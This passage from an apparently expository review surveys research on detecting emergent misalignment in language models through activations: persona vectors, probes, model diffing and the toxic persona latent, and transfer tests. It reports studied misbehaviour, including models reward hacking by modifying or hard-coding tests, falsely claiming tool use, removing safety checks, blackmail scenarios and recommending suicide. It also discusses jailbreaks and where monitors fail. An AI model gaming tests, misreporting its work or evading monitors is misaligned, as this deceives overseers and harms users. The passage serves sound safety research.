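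Comparing two answers to the same prompt, unlike taking a single reading, cancels any difference in intercept between topics, because both answers concern the same topic. However, it requires the model to write its own answer to every prompt in the dataset.

The projection difference predicted which of the team's datasets would produce which traits. The researchers then applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with language models. They selected samples with high, random and low values, and fine-tuned a model on each set. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and those trained on the low samples usually showed less. The pattern persisted after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. The projection difference therefore reflected features of the data that affected later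 behaviour but were not caught by reading the text.

### Adding the trait during training

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to counter unwanted changes. Subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Preventative steering worked better and barely lowered MMLU scores. In this method, they added the vector while the model trained on the bad data and stopped adding it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights.

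Tang and colleagues tested this method with the unmodified extraction procedure on the same two models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and varied the steering coefficient from 0 to 3. MMLU scores again stayed roughly constant, but the traits weakened much less than the original results might suggest. At a coefficient of 3, sycophancy remained at 28% in Llama, 60% in the smaller Qwen model and 76% in the larger one, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three. Chen and colleagues had found that the same coefficient eliminated evil in a model trained on wrong medical advice. Their experiment involved a different trait and training data that displayed it less directly, and either difference could explain the gap.

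The side effects of steering are better evidence of what the vectors measure. Tang and colleagues also tested how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench. Steering with the hallucination vector cut compliance from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model. Most of this change occurred at coefficients up to 1.25, when all the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. So the vector affected refusal far more than hallucination.

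This is probably partly because the hallucination data had itself damaged refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophancy data, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering counteracted this damage. The extraction prompts may also link hallucination to compliance, because a model that must invent facts has to answer where it would normally decline. The direction could then partly represent willingness to answer anything. The audit ran each setting only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but compliance fell sharply in every model. A high reading on this vector could therefore mean that a model makes things up, that it has stopped refusing, or both.

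### Sycophancy as a single score

None of these experiments measures a separate slope for each symptom. The judge gives each answer a single sycophancy score, whether the answer flatters the user or accepts a false claim. The fine-tuning and screening experiments usefully vary the origin of the fault, but they score the result with the same guide each time. The refusal tests by Tang and colleagues cover another behaviour, but not one that anyone would expect from the descriptions of sycophancy or hallucination.

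Even the initial description of a trait can emphasise one symptom over others. Lambert gives "excessive agreeableness and flattery" as an example description of sycophancy, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. So two teams can build vectors with the same name from rather different answers.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, come closer to testing across symptoms. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to play sycophantic characters, such as a yes-man and a cheerleader, and contrasting ones, such as a critic and a blunt adviser. They averaged the model's activations over many answers to get a vector for each character, and took the difference between the two groups' averages as the direction for sycophancy. They built a second set of directions from deceptive and honest characters. On five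 sycophancy datasets and five deception datasets not used to build them, the directions separated good from bad answers better than chance, without any labelled examples from those datasets.

Mahadik and Skapars also trained ordinary probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Probes given the full activation often failed on the new dataset. They usually did better when given only three numbers per answer, which were the answer's positions along the three directions in which the characters differed most. The improvement was largest where the ordinary probe had transferred badly, but some probes became worse on the dataset they were trained on. Discarding most of the activation presumably removes cues specific to one dataset, such as its phrasing, along with some useful information. Probes still transferred poorly between two groups of sycophancy datasets (see "Sycophancy as one trait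 or several"). The study covers only two small Llama models, but it suggests that contrasts between many characters give a marker that transfers better between datasets than one built from a single test's labels.

### When the model plays another character

Researchers usually build trait vectors from a model in its default role of helpful assistant, or from prompts that push it slightly out of that role, but models don't always stay that close to it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions for 275 characters and concluded that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant's region of activation space. A marker calibrated on the assistant may therefore be applied to a model that is, in effect, playing a different character.

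*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, describes experiments that repeatedly extract trait vectors from a model prompted to play various characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the character, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and characters. The effect of steering and the accuracy of probes also varied with these differences. According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the standard assistant, which is where a monitor would be most useful.

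Of these findings, the loss of probe performance matters most, because different directions can still give the same readings. For example, suppose each activation is a pair of equal numbers, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, with a cosine of zero, but they order every activation identically. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Gilg and colleagues trained separate probes of preference for seven characters and found an average cosine of only 0.09 between them, yet each probe carried useful information about every other character's preferences. A low cosine is therefore a reason to test an old marker on the new character, but it doesn't show that the marker has failed.

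### Three attempts to warn of a harmful action

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi took on a harder task, testing whether an internal reading could warn of harmful text or harmful tool use before the model produced it. They tried three methods in three model families, and each method failed an important check.

The team's first marker was a direction that perfectly distinguished a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original, with an AUC of 1.000. The team then tested it on prefills, in which researchers write the opening of the assistant's answer and let the model continue. The model continued unsafely in 342 cases, and the reading did not cross the alarm threshold in any of them. It also stayed below the threshold in all 143 contexts that the team audited just before the assistant's turn.

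The direction may have separated the models by some harmless effect of fine-tuning, such as a habit of phrasing. But the count of alarms doesn't rule out that readings were higher before unsafe continuations than before safe ones, with all of them below the threshold. In that case, the problem would be a shifted intercept rather than a slope of zero, and a lower threshold might have made the marker work. A developer who had fixed the threshold in advance would still have received no warnings.

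For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team trained probes on the last token of unsafe prefills. The prompt's subject area could be decoded from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, while the best probe of future behaviour reached 0.801. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the earlier worked example, an AUC of 0.801 corresponds to a separation of about 1.2 standard deviations, so a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch roughly a third of the unsafe continuations. Accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the team trained a probe in one subject area and applied it to another, it gave no improvement in five of six combinations. Much of what the probe had learned was evidently tied to the subject.

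The last experiment used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But where two versions of the scenario began identically, the model's states were indistinguishable until the versions diverged, so earlier readings could not predict which version would lead to which action. Steering with emotion directions did affect behaviour, but the evidence that the effect was specific to emotions weakened when the team compared them with learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. If steering towards cats also changes behaviour, a change after steering towards an emotion doesn't show that the emotion was responsible.

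The result with identical openings is almost inevitable, because a transformer's activations depend on the text it has read and can't differ before the text does. This result shows that a marker can't predict events whose cause has not yet appeared, but it doesn't count against a marker for a disposition, which a model has whether or not anything later brings it out. The failures on Qwen and Llama are a more serious problem for markers of dispositions, because the relevant circumstances were already in the text and the readings mostly reflected something else.

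### A signal that follows the model's preferences

Gilg and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with preferences. They showed a model two tasks at a time, let it choose which to complete, and used many such choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations at the token that ends the user's message:

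predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w is the preference vector and b is a constant. The 6,000 tasks came from five sources and covered 14 topics, from mathematics and fiction to harmful requests. The team trained the probe on 4,000 of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

In Gemma-3-27B, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 on new tasks. When the team left a whole topic out of the training data and tested on that topic, the correlation was still 0.83. For the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse in every comparison.

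The researchers then changed the model's preferences but kept the tasks fixed, so a marker that registered only a task's topic would have stayed the same. A prompt such as "you adore cheese" raised both the predicted utility of tasks about cheese and the model's tendency to choose them. Across such prompts, the two changes correlated at about 0.95 for the targeted tasks. In another test, the researchers altered one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. Among 50 tasks, the one that matched the altered sentence showed the largest change in predicted utility in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

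Another test measured the evil-character reversal mentioned in the previous section. The team paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topic and supplied answers that fulfilled each request. In Gemma's default role, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When the model played the evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text-embedding probe also rated harmful tasks lower in the default role, but this did not reverse for the evil character. A control character that merely claimed to have experiences of its own reduced the gap without reversing it. The reversal appeared only on Gemma with these prepared answers. On Qwen, and on Gemma when the team took the reading at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

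Steering confirmed that the direction affected Gemma's choices. When the team added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99% across the range of strengths they report. A random direction of equal size had no such effect. This is a weaker control than the unrelated concepts Fomin and colleagues used, because a random direction may not represent anything in the model. However, the effect depended on which task the researchers steered, and it would be surprising if a direction for an unrelated concept, such as cats, did the same.

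### Why the preference vector held up better

The training data was much more varied for some markers than for others. The Qwen direction of Fomin and colleagues came from a contrast between two versions of one model, and any consistent difference between them could have produced it. The preference probe had to predict a graded quantity over thousands of tasks from many topics, where a cue that worked for mathematics would often fail for fiction. Gilg and colleagues tested the importance of variety by training probes on a total of 2,000 tasks, taken either from one character or from four. The probes' correlation with the preferences of characters they had not seen was 0.49 on average after training on one character, and 0.71 after training on four.

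Another of their experiments shows why a narrow test can mislead. They removed the preference vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted preferences almost as well on tasks like those in the training data, but their performance on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. The activations therefore contain many directions that predict preferences on familiar topics, but only one of those the team found also worked on new topics. Testing only on familiar topics would have given researchers little reason to choose one probe over another. Similarly, a direction with an AUC of 1.000 on the contrast that produced it may fail on other prompts.

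The two studies also asked different questions. The preference probe measures how much the model values a task it has already seen, and the model uses something like that value when it chooses. Fomin and colleagues wanted to know what an agent would do several steps into a situation, which depends on more than its current state reveals. The studies also measured success differently. A correlation, like an AUC, ignores any constant shift in the readings. Nobody has shown that a threshold set on the default assistant would work for the other characters, and the preference vector might have failed that test too.

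Its success with other characters was also only partial. The assistant's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the evil character. Predictions from the probe trained on the assistant did better, at +0.24, but that accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's preferences. Among pairs of characters other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.67) than with those of the character it was reading (0.43).

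Because the signal follows the character, a high reading doesn't show whether a task is harmful. The effect of steering also depended on the character. Adding the vector made Gemma more evil when it was already playing the evil character, but left the default assistant at the bottom of the evilness scale. No single threshold on this direction could serve as a marker of misalignment. An auditor could instead present matched harmful and harmless tasks and measure the gap between their readings, as the team did when it found −4.52 for the assistant and +1.15 for the evil character. As with the projection difference, subtraction would remove shifts that affect both readings equally. On Qwen this gap narrowed without changing sign, so an auditor would have to decide how small a gap should count as a warning.

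Prompts produced most of these characters, but developers usually worry about traits that come from training. Results for those traits conflict. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to eleven versions of the model fine-tuned to have different characters, including one trained to conceal malice in apparently helpful advice. The probe predicted the preferences of all eleven better than the assistant's own preferences did, at least when the best layer was chosen for each. When they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, however, the original probe's correlation with the new preferences was −0.10. A new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71, so the preferences could still be read from the model's activations, but not along the original direction.

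This seems at odds with the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues, which did follow the effects of fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models keep the preferences of different characters more separate, and the successful tests on fine-tuned models all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The measurements also differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues needed only one average per model, which largely cancels noise and can reveal even a shallow slope, whereas Gilg and colleagues had to order about 1,200 tasks correctly within a single model. Measuring the average shift of the fine-tuned sadist along an evil persona vector would help decide between these explanations. A clear shift would suggest that the difference in measurement is responsible, and the lack of one would suggest that model size is.

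## Comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have to name a trait before they can build a persona vector for it, which is a weakness when a model changes unexpectedly, as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on insecure code. In model diffing, researchers instead run the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, find the latents whose activation has changed, and only then work out what those latents represent. Wang and colleagues used this method to look for the cause of emergent misalignment.

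### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The researchers needed misaligned models and similar models without the misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then answer each question three times, giving a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. When a user asks about nosebleeds after visits to the sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin, which thins the blood, beforehand. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not.

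They trained the sparse autoencoder on the base model, GPT-4o as it was before post-training, using middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They expected the relevant concepts to have formed during pretraining. The autoencoder then stayed fixed, so a given latent is the same direction in every copy of the model. For each latent i, they computed

Δᵢ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before,

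over the tokens of 44 conversations that tend to bring out misalignment, leaving out system prompts. They averaged Δᵢ across nine misaligned models (eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code), ranked the latents by the result and kept the top 1,000.

The team then steered the original GPT-4o by adding each of the 1,000 latents at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then interpreted the ten latents with the strongest effect. Subtracting these latents from the fine-tuned models also reduced the models' misalignment.

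Steering greatly changed which latents were selected. The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked only tenth by rise in activation, another of the final ten ranked 573rd, and none of the nine latents that rose most made the final ten. A developer who monitored only the largest changes would have monitored the wrong latents.

### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues call the strongest latent the "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. One of OpenAI's examples is a wartime transcript in which a German pilot laughs about firing on a crowd. In conversations with the chat model, the latent is most active on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The latent's peak activation distinguished these from ordinary requests with an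 AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this latent and asked it to design a religion, it proposed one based on control and ritual sacrifice.

The AUC of 0.93 is the more informative figure because both groups of prompts try to obtain forbidden content. It suggests that the latent responds more to adopting a certain kind of character than to harmful requests in general, so a user who pastes in a jailbreak can raise the reading of a normal model. Readings from two models are therefore comparable only on the same prompts.

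Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the answers in the data. When Wang and colleagues added this latent to the original GPT-4o without any training, the loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on almost all the correct ones. So activating the toxic persona is, by itself, one way to fit bad advice, which would explain why training on wrong advice about cars raises the latent. The character's other habits come with it. This supports the idea that persona directions are gateway features.

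The team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". It received only scores during this training, so it could not have copied these characters from example answers.

The latent doesn't account for all of the misalignment. According to OpenAI, subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

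### Readings across datasets and after retraining

Across the code and advice datasets, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the latents that steer misalignment best, the average activation on a single prompt was often enough to distinguish the two groups, although prompts designed to elicit misalignment worked better than unrelated ones.

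Perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds when researchers have 2.1 million latents to choose from. Suppose there were nine misaligned and nine aligned models, and every latent changed at random. Any one latent would place all nine misaligned models above all nine aligned ones with a probability of 1 in 48,620, so about 43 latents would do so by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the toxic persona latent, because a random latent wouldn't also control misalignment under steering. But the team had used many of the same models to choose it, so results on other models are a better test. (The section "Testing one direction on models misaligned by different data" covers direct comparisons of directions across datasets.)

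One such test varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared in the behavioural test once 25% of the examples were bad, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona latent had already risen substantially at 5% (300 bad examples), when the misalignment score was still 0%.

One possible explanation is that the test counts only answers that a grader rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for evil, so a slight shift in disposition could easily leave the score at zero. In a broader set of tests on the code mixtures, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its normal level before the other misbehaviours did, so the latent may have responded to a fault that was still narrow. Or the latent may have responded to the bad examples without any change that would ever matter to a user. These mixtures can't rule that out, because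 every series ended in misalignment. To estimate the rate of false alarms, researchers would need models in which the latent rises but the behaviour stays good even under extensive testing.

Retraining comes closer to the problem of changing symptoms. The team took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on correct health advice. After 35 short training steps, its misalignment score was only 0.5%, and a developer might well conclude that the problem was fixed. The toxic persona latent had also fallen, but it was still above its original level. By the end of the retraining, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. The latent therefore stayed raised in a model that had lost most of its measured misalignment but kept more of its tendency to write insecure code. This is a single comparison, and nobody tested whether the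 latent caused the remaining insecure code.

### A model trained to reward hack

Reward hacking was a harder test because it looks quite different from giving villainous answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by modifying tests, skipping them or hard-coding their answers. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time.

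The GPT-4o and o3-mini models trained on cheating solutions both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The researchers then ran three other tests. In the first, the model needed a tool it didn't have, and could admit this or confidently invent a result. In the second, it could remove safety checks while making a system more efficient. In the third, it got questions about events after its training data ended. Compared with models trained on honest solutions, the cheating GPT-4o did worse on all three tests and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two.

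In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent was also more active in the cheating model than in the honest one. This is the study's best evidence for a marker that works across symptoms. The researchers had found the latent through bad advice and insecure code, and the cheating model got a perfect score on the test they used to find it. But the rise was smaller than in the broadly misaligned models, which may mean that the latent's activity increases less steeply with reward hacking. A developer who set an alarm threshold using models trained on bad advice might then have missed the cheating model. There are also no latent readings for the model that discovered cheating for itself, only for GPT-4o, which learned from written examples.

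Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it more willing to remove safety checks and to invent facts about recent events, but didn't make it pretend to have used tools. When the team repeated the diffing procedure on the cheating model, they found a latent for characters who lie to one another, which was among the most effective at producing false claims of tool use. Another latent, for descriptions of crimes, had the strongest effect on the removal of safety checks. A rise in the toxic persona latent could therefore help detect a problem in a model that reward hacks, even though other latents contribute more to its misbehaviour.

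Some misaligned models show little activity in the toxic persona latent. OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations, which it trained to answer every request. This version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked how to handle a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data sometimes increased the rate as much as threefold, mainly through more answers of the same kinds, but the latent was not very active in models trained on human data. The suicide recommendations seem to have a different source from the villainous answers of the other models.

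### One latent or a pattern over several

Most of the remaining nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction. One activates on long passages of sarcastic advice, another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and a third on understatement. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but clearly distinct.

The latents also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could make it give false answers. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained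 on obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that no model's profile of misbehaviour matched the profile produced by steering with any single latent.

This weakens the case for one common cause, but the toxic persona latent can still be a marker, because a marker doesn't have to cause the misbehaviour it indicates. The latent could rise in every misaligned model because bad data tends to raise several latents together, each producing a different part of the misbehaviour. It would fail as a marker if some other kind of training raised only the latents for deception.

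The models' patterns of active latents contain some of the missing information. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the latents for satire and sarcastic fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate the latent for understatement. A developer could therefore combine the latents in a weighted sum,

reading = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₀Δ₁₀,

but choosing ten weights requires many models with known faults, and a few dozen similar ones would make it easy to fit accidents of the data.

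A simpler rule is to raise an alarm when any of the ten latents is high, but this produces more false alarms. If each latent independently gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the rule would give one 40% of the time. To bring the total back to 5%, the developer would have to raise each threshold from 1.645 to about 2.57 standard deviations. A symptom that separates one latent by 3 standard deviations would then trigger an alarm about two thirds of the time, instead of the 91% in the earlier worked example. The real latents are correlated, so the increase in false alarms and the loss of detection would probably both be smaller.

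The pattern should also include latents whose activation falls during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applied the same procedure to the 1,000 latents whose activation had decreased most. The largest decrease was in a latent that is normally active at the start of every assistant answer and on explanatory web text. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherence. However, many of the latents that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Answers with less activation of the assistant latent were creative and whimsical. Low activation could therefore come from a harmless model writing playfully, and would be more worrying if the toxic persona latent were also highly active.

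*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation for such changes, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and play them consistently. If so, a misaligned model may not have settled into a villainous character, and a persona latent would be a less direct measure of what has gone wrong.

### A replication on four open-weight models

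In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four smaller models with published weights, training each on bad medical, legal or security advice. They subtracted the activations of a copy trained on good advice in the same subject, rather than those of the original model as Wang and colleagues had done. This improved the comparison because changes that any training on that subject would cause largely cancel out.

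The team picked about 30 latents per model from those that had shifted most, choosing ones with descriptions that seemed relevant, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They then steered the well-behaved models with each latent, keeping the same limit of 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
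|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62% came from a latent in Gemma 3 that activates on attempts to switch the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode, so it closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Steering with randomly chosen latents from the same shifted group almost never caused coherent misalignment in the three models where the team tried it. Earlier work had also identified three of the four effective Llama latents, using a different selection method. So the basic finding isn't specific to GPT-4o or to one autoencoder.

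Like the original study, the replication found that how far a latent had shifted did not predict how well it steered the model, and that the best latents for causing misalignment were not always the best for removing it. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak latent reduced misalignment from 35% to 5% in the medical model but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one.

In Gemma 3, the jailbreak latent ranked 87th, 120th and 92nd by rise in activation after legal, medical and security training, and a latent for sarcastic asides ranked 30th, 24th and 32nd. A latent for advocating lethal force ranked 200th after legal training and 4,063rd after medical training, and its activation fell after security training. Steering with any of the three caused misalignment, but only the first two rose consistently across the datasets, so the lethal-force latent would be a poor marker.

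Vetter and colleagues then investigated where 23 latents that cause misalignment come from by searching a million web documents for those that most activated each one. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or coercive control. The latents related to sarcasm were active on texts about many different subjects that shared a mocking tone. The models' pretraining data is secret, so these documents show only the kind of text that may have formed the latents.

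When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each latent, the matching latent's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases. The models did not become coherently misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable questions, and often became incoherent instead. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on them produced misalignment rates of up to about 10%. Random documents used in the same way had a weaker effect.

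Developers who monitor a villain latent may get false alarms, because the latent may be more active in a model recently trained on a lot of text about villains, even if the model is no more inclined to act like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role, which training on plain web text may not do. If so, a high reading should matter more when the assistant is speaking for itself than when it is writing a villain's lines for a novelist.

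### Traces of the training data

A broader objection is that any narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces in a model's activations, whether or not it creates a fault. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were fine-tuned from. It averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding this average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made the model produce text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for an innocent piece of writing.

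An AI agent with access to the traces and five queries to the models identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 queries and no access to the traces did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If every training example shares some feature, the model can reduce its loss by representing that feature constantly, even where it is irrelevant. In support, they found that removing the average difference made three models worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, at least in models trained on false facts.

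A trace of the subject matter can't explain the toxic persona latent, because the latent's activation rose after fine-tuning on bad health or car advice but did not rise in the same way after fine-tuning on good advice about either. Successful steering is weaker evidence against this explanation, since Minder and colleagues could also steer with their traces. But their steering brought back the subject of the training data, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o misbehave on subjects unrelated to code or car repairs.

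The objection applies more strongly to the size of the signal. The bad datasets share no subject, but every example in each of them is bad, so constantly representing badness helps the model fit them. The signal may therefore be much stronger than an accidental fault would produce, as with other model organisms. The 5% mixtures are somewhat reassuring, because the latent's activation rose even with 19 good examples for every bad one. However, the good examples answered the same kind of question, so they may dilute the signal less than random web text would. To settle this, researchers could mix plenty of unrelated data into the training of misaligned models and check whether the latent still separates them from the controls.

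### A known fault and a short fine-tune

Wang and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy. They knew what fault they were looking for, and had prompts that reliably elicited it and a grader that could detect it. An auditor who suspects an unknown fault has none of these, yet the procedure uses the prompts to rank the latents and then to judge the effect of steering.

The team tested whether the ranking would work without the evaluation prompts by using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor willing to interpret the top 100 would have found all four. The other six latents ranked much lower, two of them outside the top 1,000. This version still requires access to the bad data, and it gives the auditor no behaviour to measure when steering.

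Their comparison also covered only a short fine-tune on narrow data, so the model's internal representations probably stayed much the same, and misalignment was likely among the most noticeable changes. After months of varied post-training, thousands of harmless changes could rank above it, and an autoencoder trained on the old model might describe the new one badly. For this situation, Wang and colleagues suggest crosscoders, which learn a shared set of latents from both models. The section "Developers' audits of successive released models" covers the use of latents on such models.

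Reward hacking in production training would be a more realistic test. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others on natural emergent misalignment in this setting as part of the evidence that misspecified rewards can also cause broad misalignment. In such a run, nobody writes the bad examples by hand, and the model starts cheating while it is changing in many other ways. Researchers could measure the toxic persona latent at regular intervals and check whether it rises before misalignment shows up in behavioural tests. They would also need similar runs without reward hacking to measure how much the latent normally drifts.

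## Testing one direction on models misaligned by different data

The toxic persona latent became more active after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice, but Wang and colleagues had used many of the same models to choose it. In a stricter check, called a transfer test, researchers take a direction from one misaligned model, remove it from a second model trained on different bad data, and see whether the second model becomes less misaligned.

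### How the test works

Suppose two copies of one model have become misaligned, copy A through bad medical advice and copy B through reckless advice about extreme sports. Both started from the same weights, so a given direction should represent roughly the same thing in each. Researchers ask copy A open questions, let a judge sort its answers, and take the difference in means between the misaligned and the aligned ones as A's misalignment direction, v. They then ablate v in copy B by replacing every activation h with

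h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v.

If B gives far fewer misaligned answers after A's direction is removed, its misbehaviour depended on something along that direction. Removing B's own direction gives a benchmark for the size of the fall, and removing a random direction shows how much of the fall comes from simply disturbing the model.

The test can succeed even if the two directions aren't identical. Let u be the difference between B's misaligned and aligned answers. If the cosine of u and v is 0.8, removing v still leaves 60% of u's length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, but that may be too little to make most answers misaligned. When v is used as a marker, readings along it separate B's misaligned and aligned answers by |u| cos(u, v), so a cosine of 0.8 gives 80% of the separation that B's own direction would give.

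### Agreement among models trained on bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran this test on versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Ablating a direction in the same model it came from cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0% or 1%, depending on how they applied the ablation. They then took a direction from a model trained on medical advice and ablated it in a model trained on extreme sports, whose rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. This drop would be very unlikely if the direction represented only medical content.

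They also trained a version with nine very small adapters, which are additions to the weights that each change the model's activations along only one direction. Some contributed to misalignment in general and others only to bad advice on the subject of the training data, so even in these models, part of the change was specific to the data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the same kinds of model and found a similar result. It studied published Qwen model organisms trained on medical, financial and sports advice, which shared a direction at 0.90, against 0.11 for an empirical chance baseline. It also traces the shared structure to the model before harmful fine-tuning. However, all three datasets consist of people asking for advice, and all the models came from one checkpoint. The results support a shared cause across subjects, but they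 provide little evidence about data that looks quite different.

### Six directions in one Llama model

In a late draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter reached nearly the opposite conclusion after comparing directions from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were published model organisms trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and a fourth was another researcher's replication of the medical one. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious code and one on helpful but profane answers. The profanity model became verbally aggressive but still mostly gave useful information.

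The six directions fell into three groups. Cosine similarity was 0.853 between the two medical directions, 0.746 between finance and sports, and 0.412 between profanity and malicious code. Cosines between groups were near zero or negative, such as −0.235 for medical advice and profanity. The average medical direction was 100.2° from the average of the profanity and malicious-code directions. Hunter infers that misalignment has several independent mechanisms and no shared core.

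Different people trained the two medical models, so their agreement is good evidence that the direction is reproducible. The division into groups is less certain, because each direction came from a single training run. Each direction also came from the layer that gave the strongest steering for that model, and the slight differences in layer could lower the cosines. Hunter trained both models in the third group, so their similarity may partly reflect a common training procedure. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component that its results section rejects.

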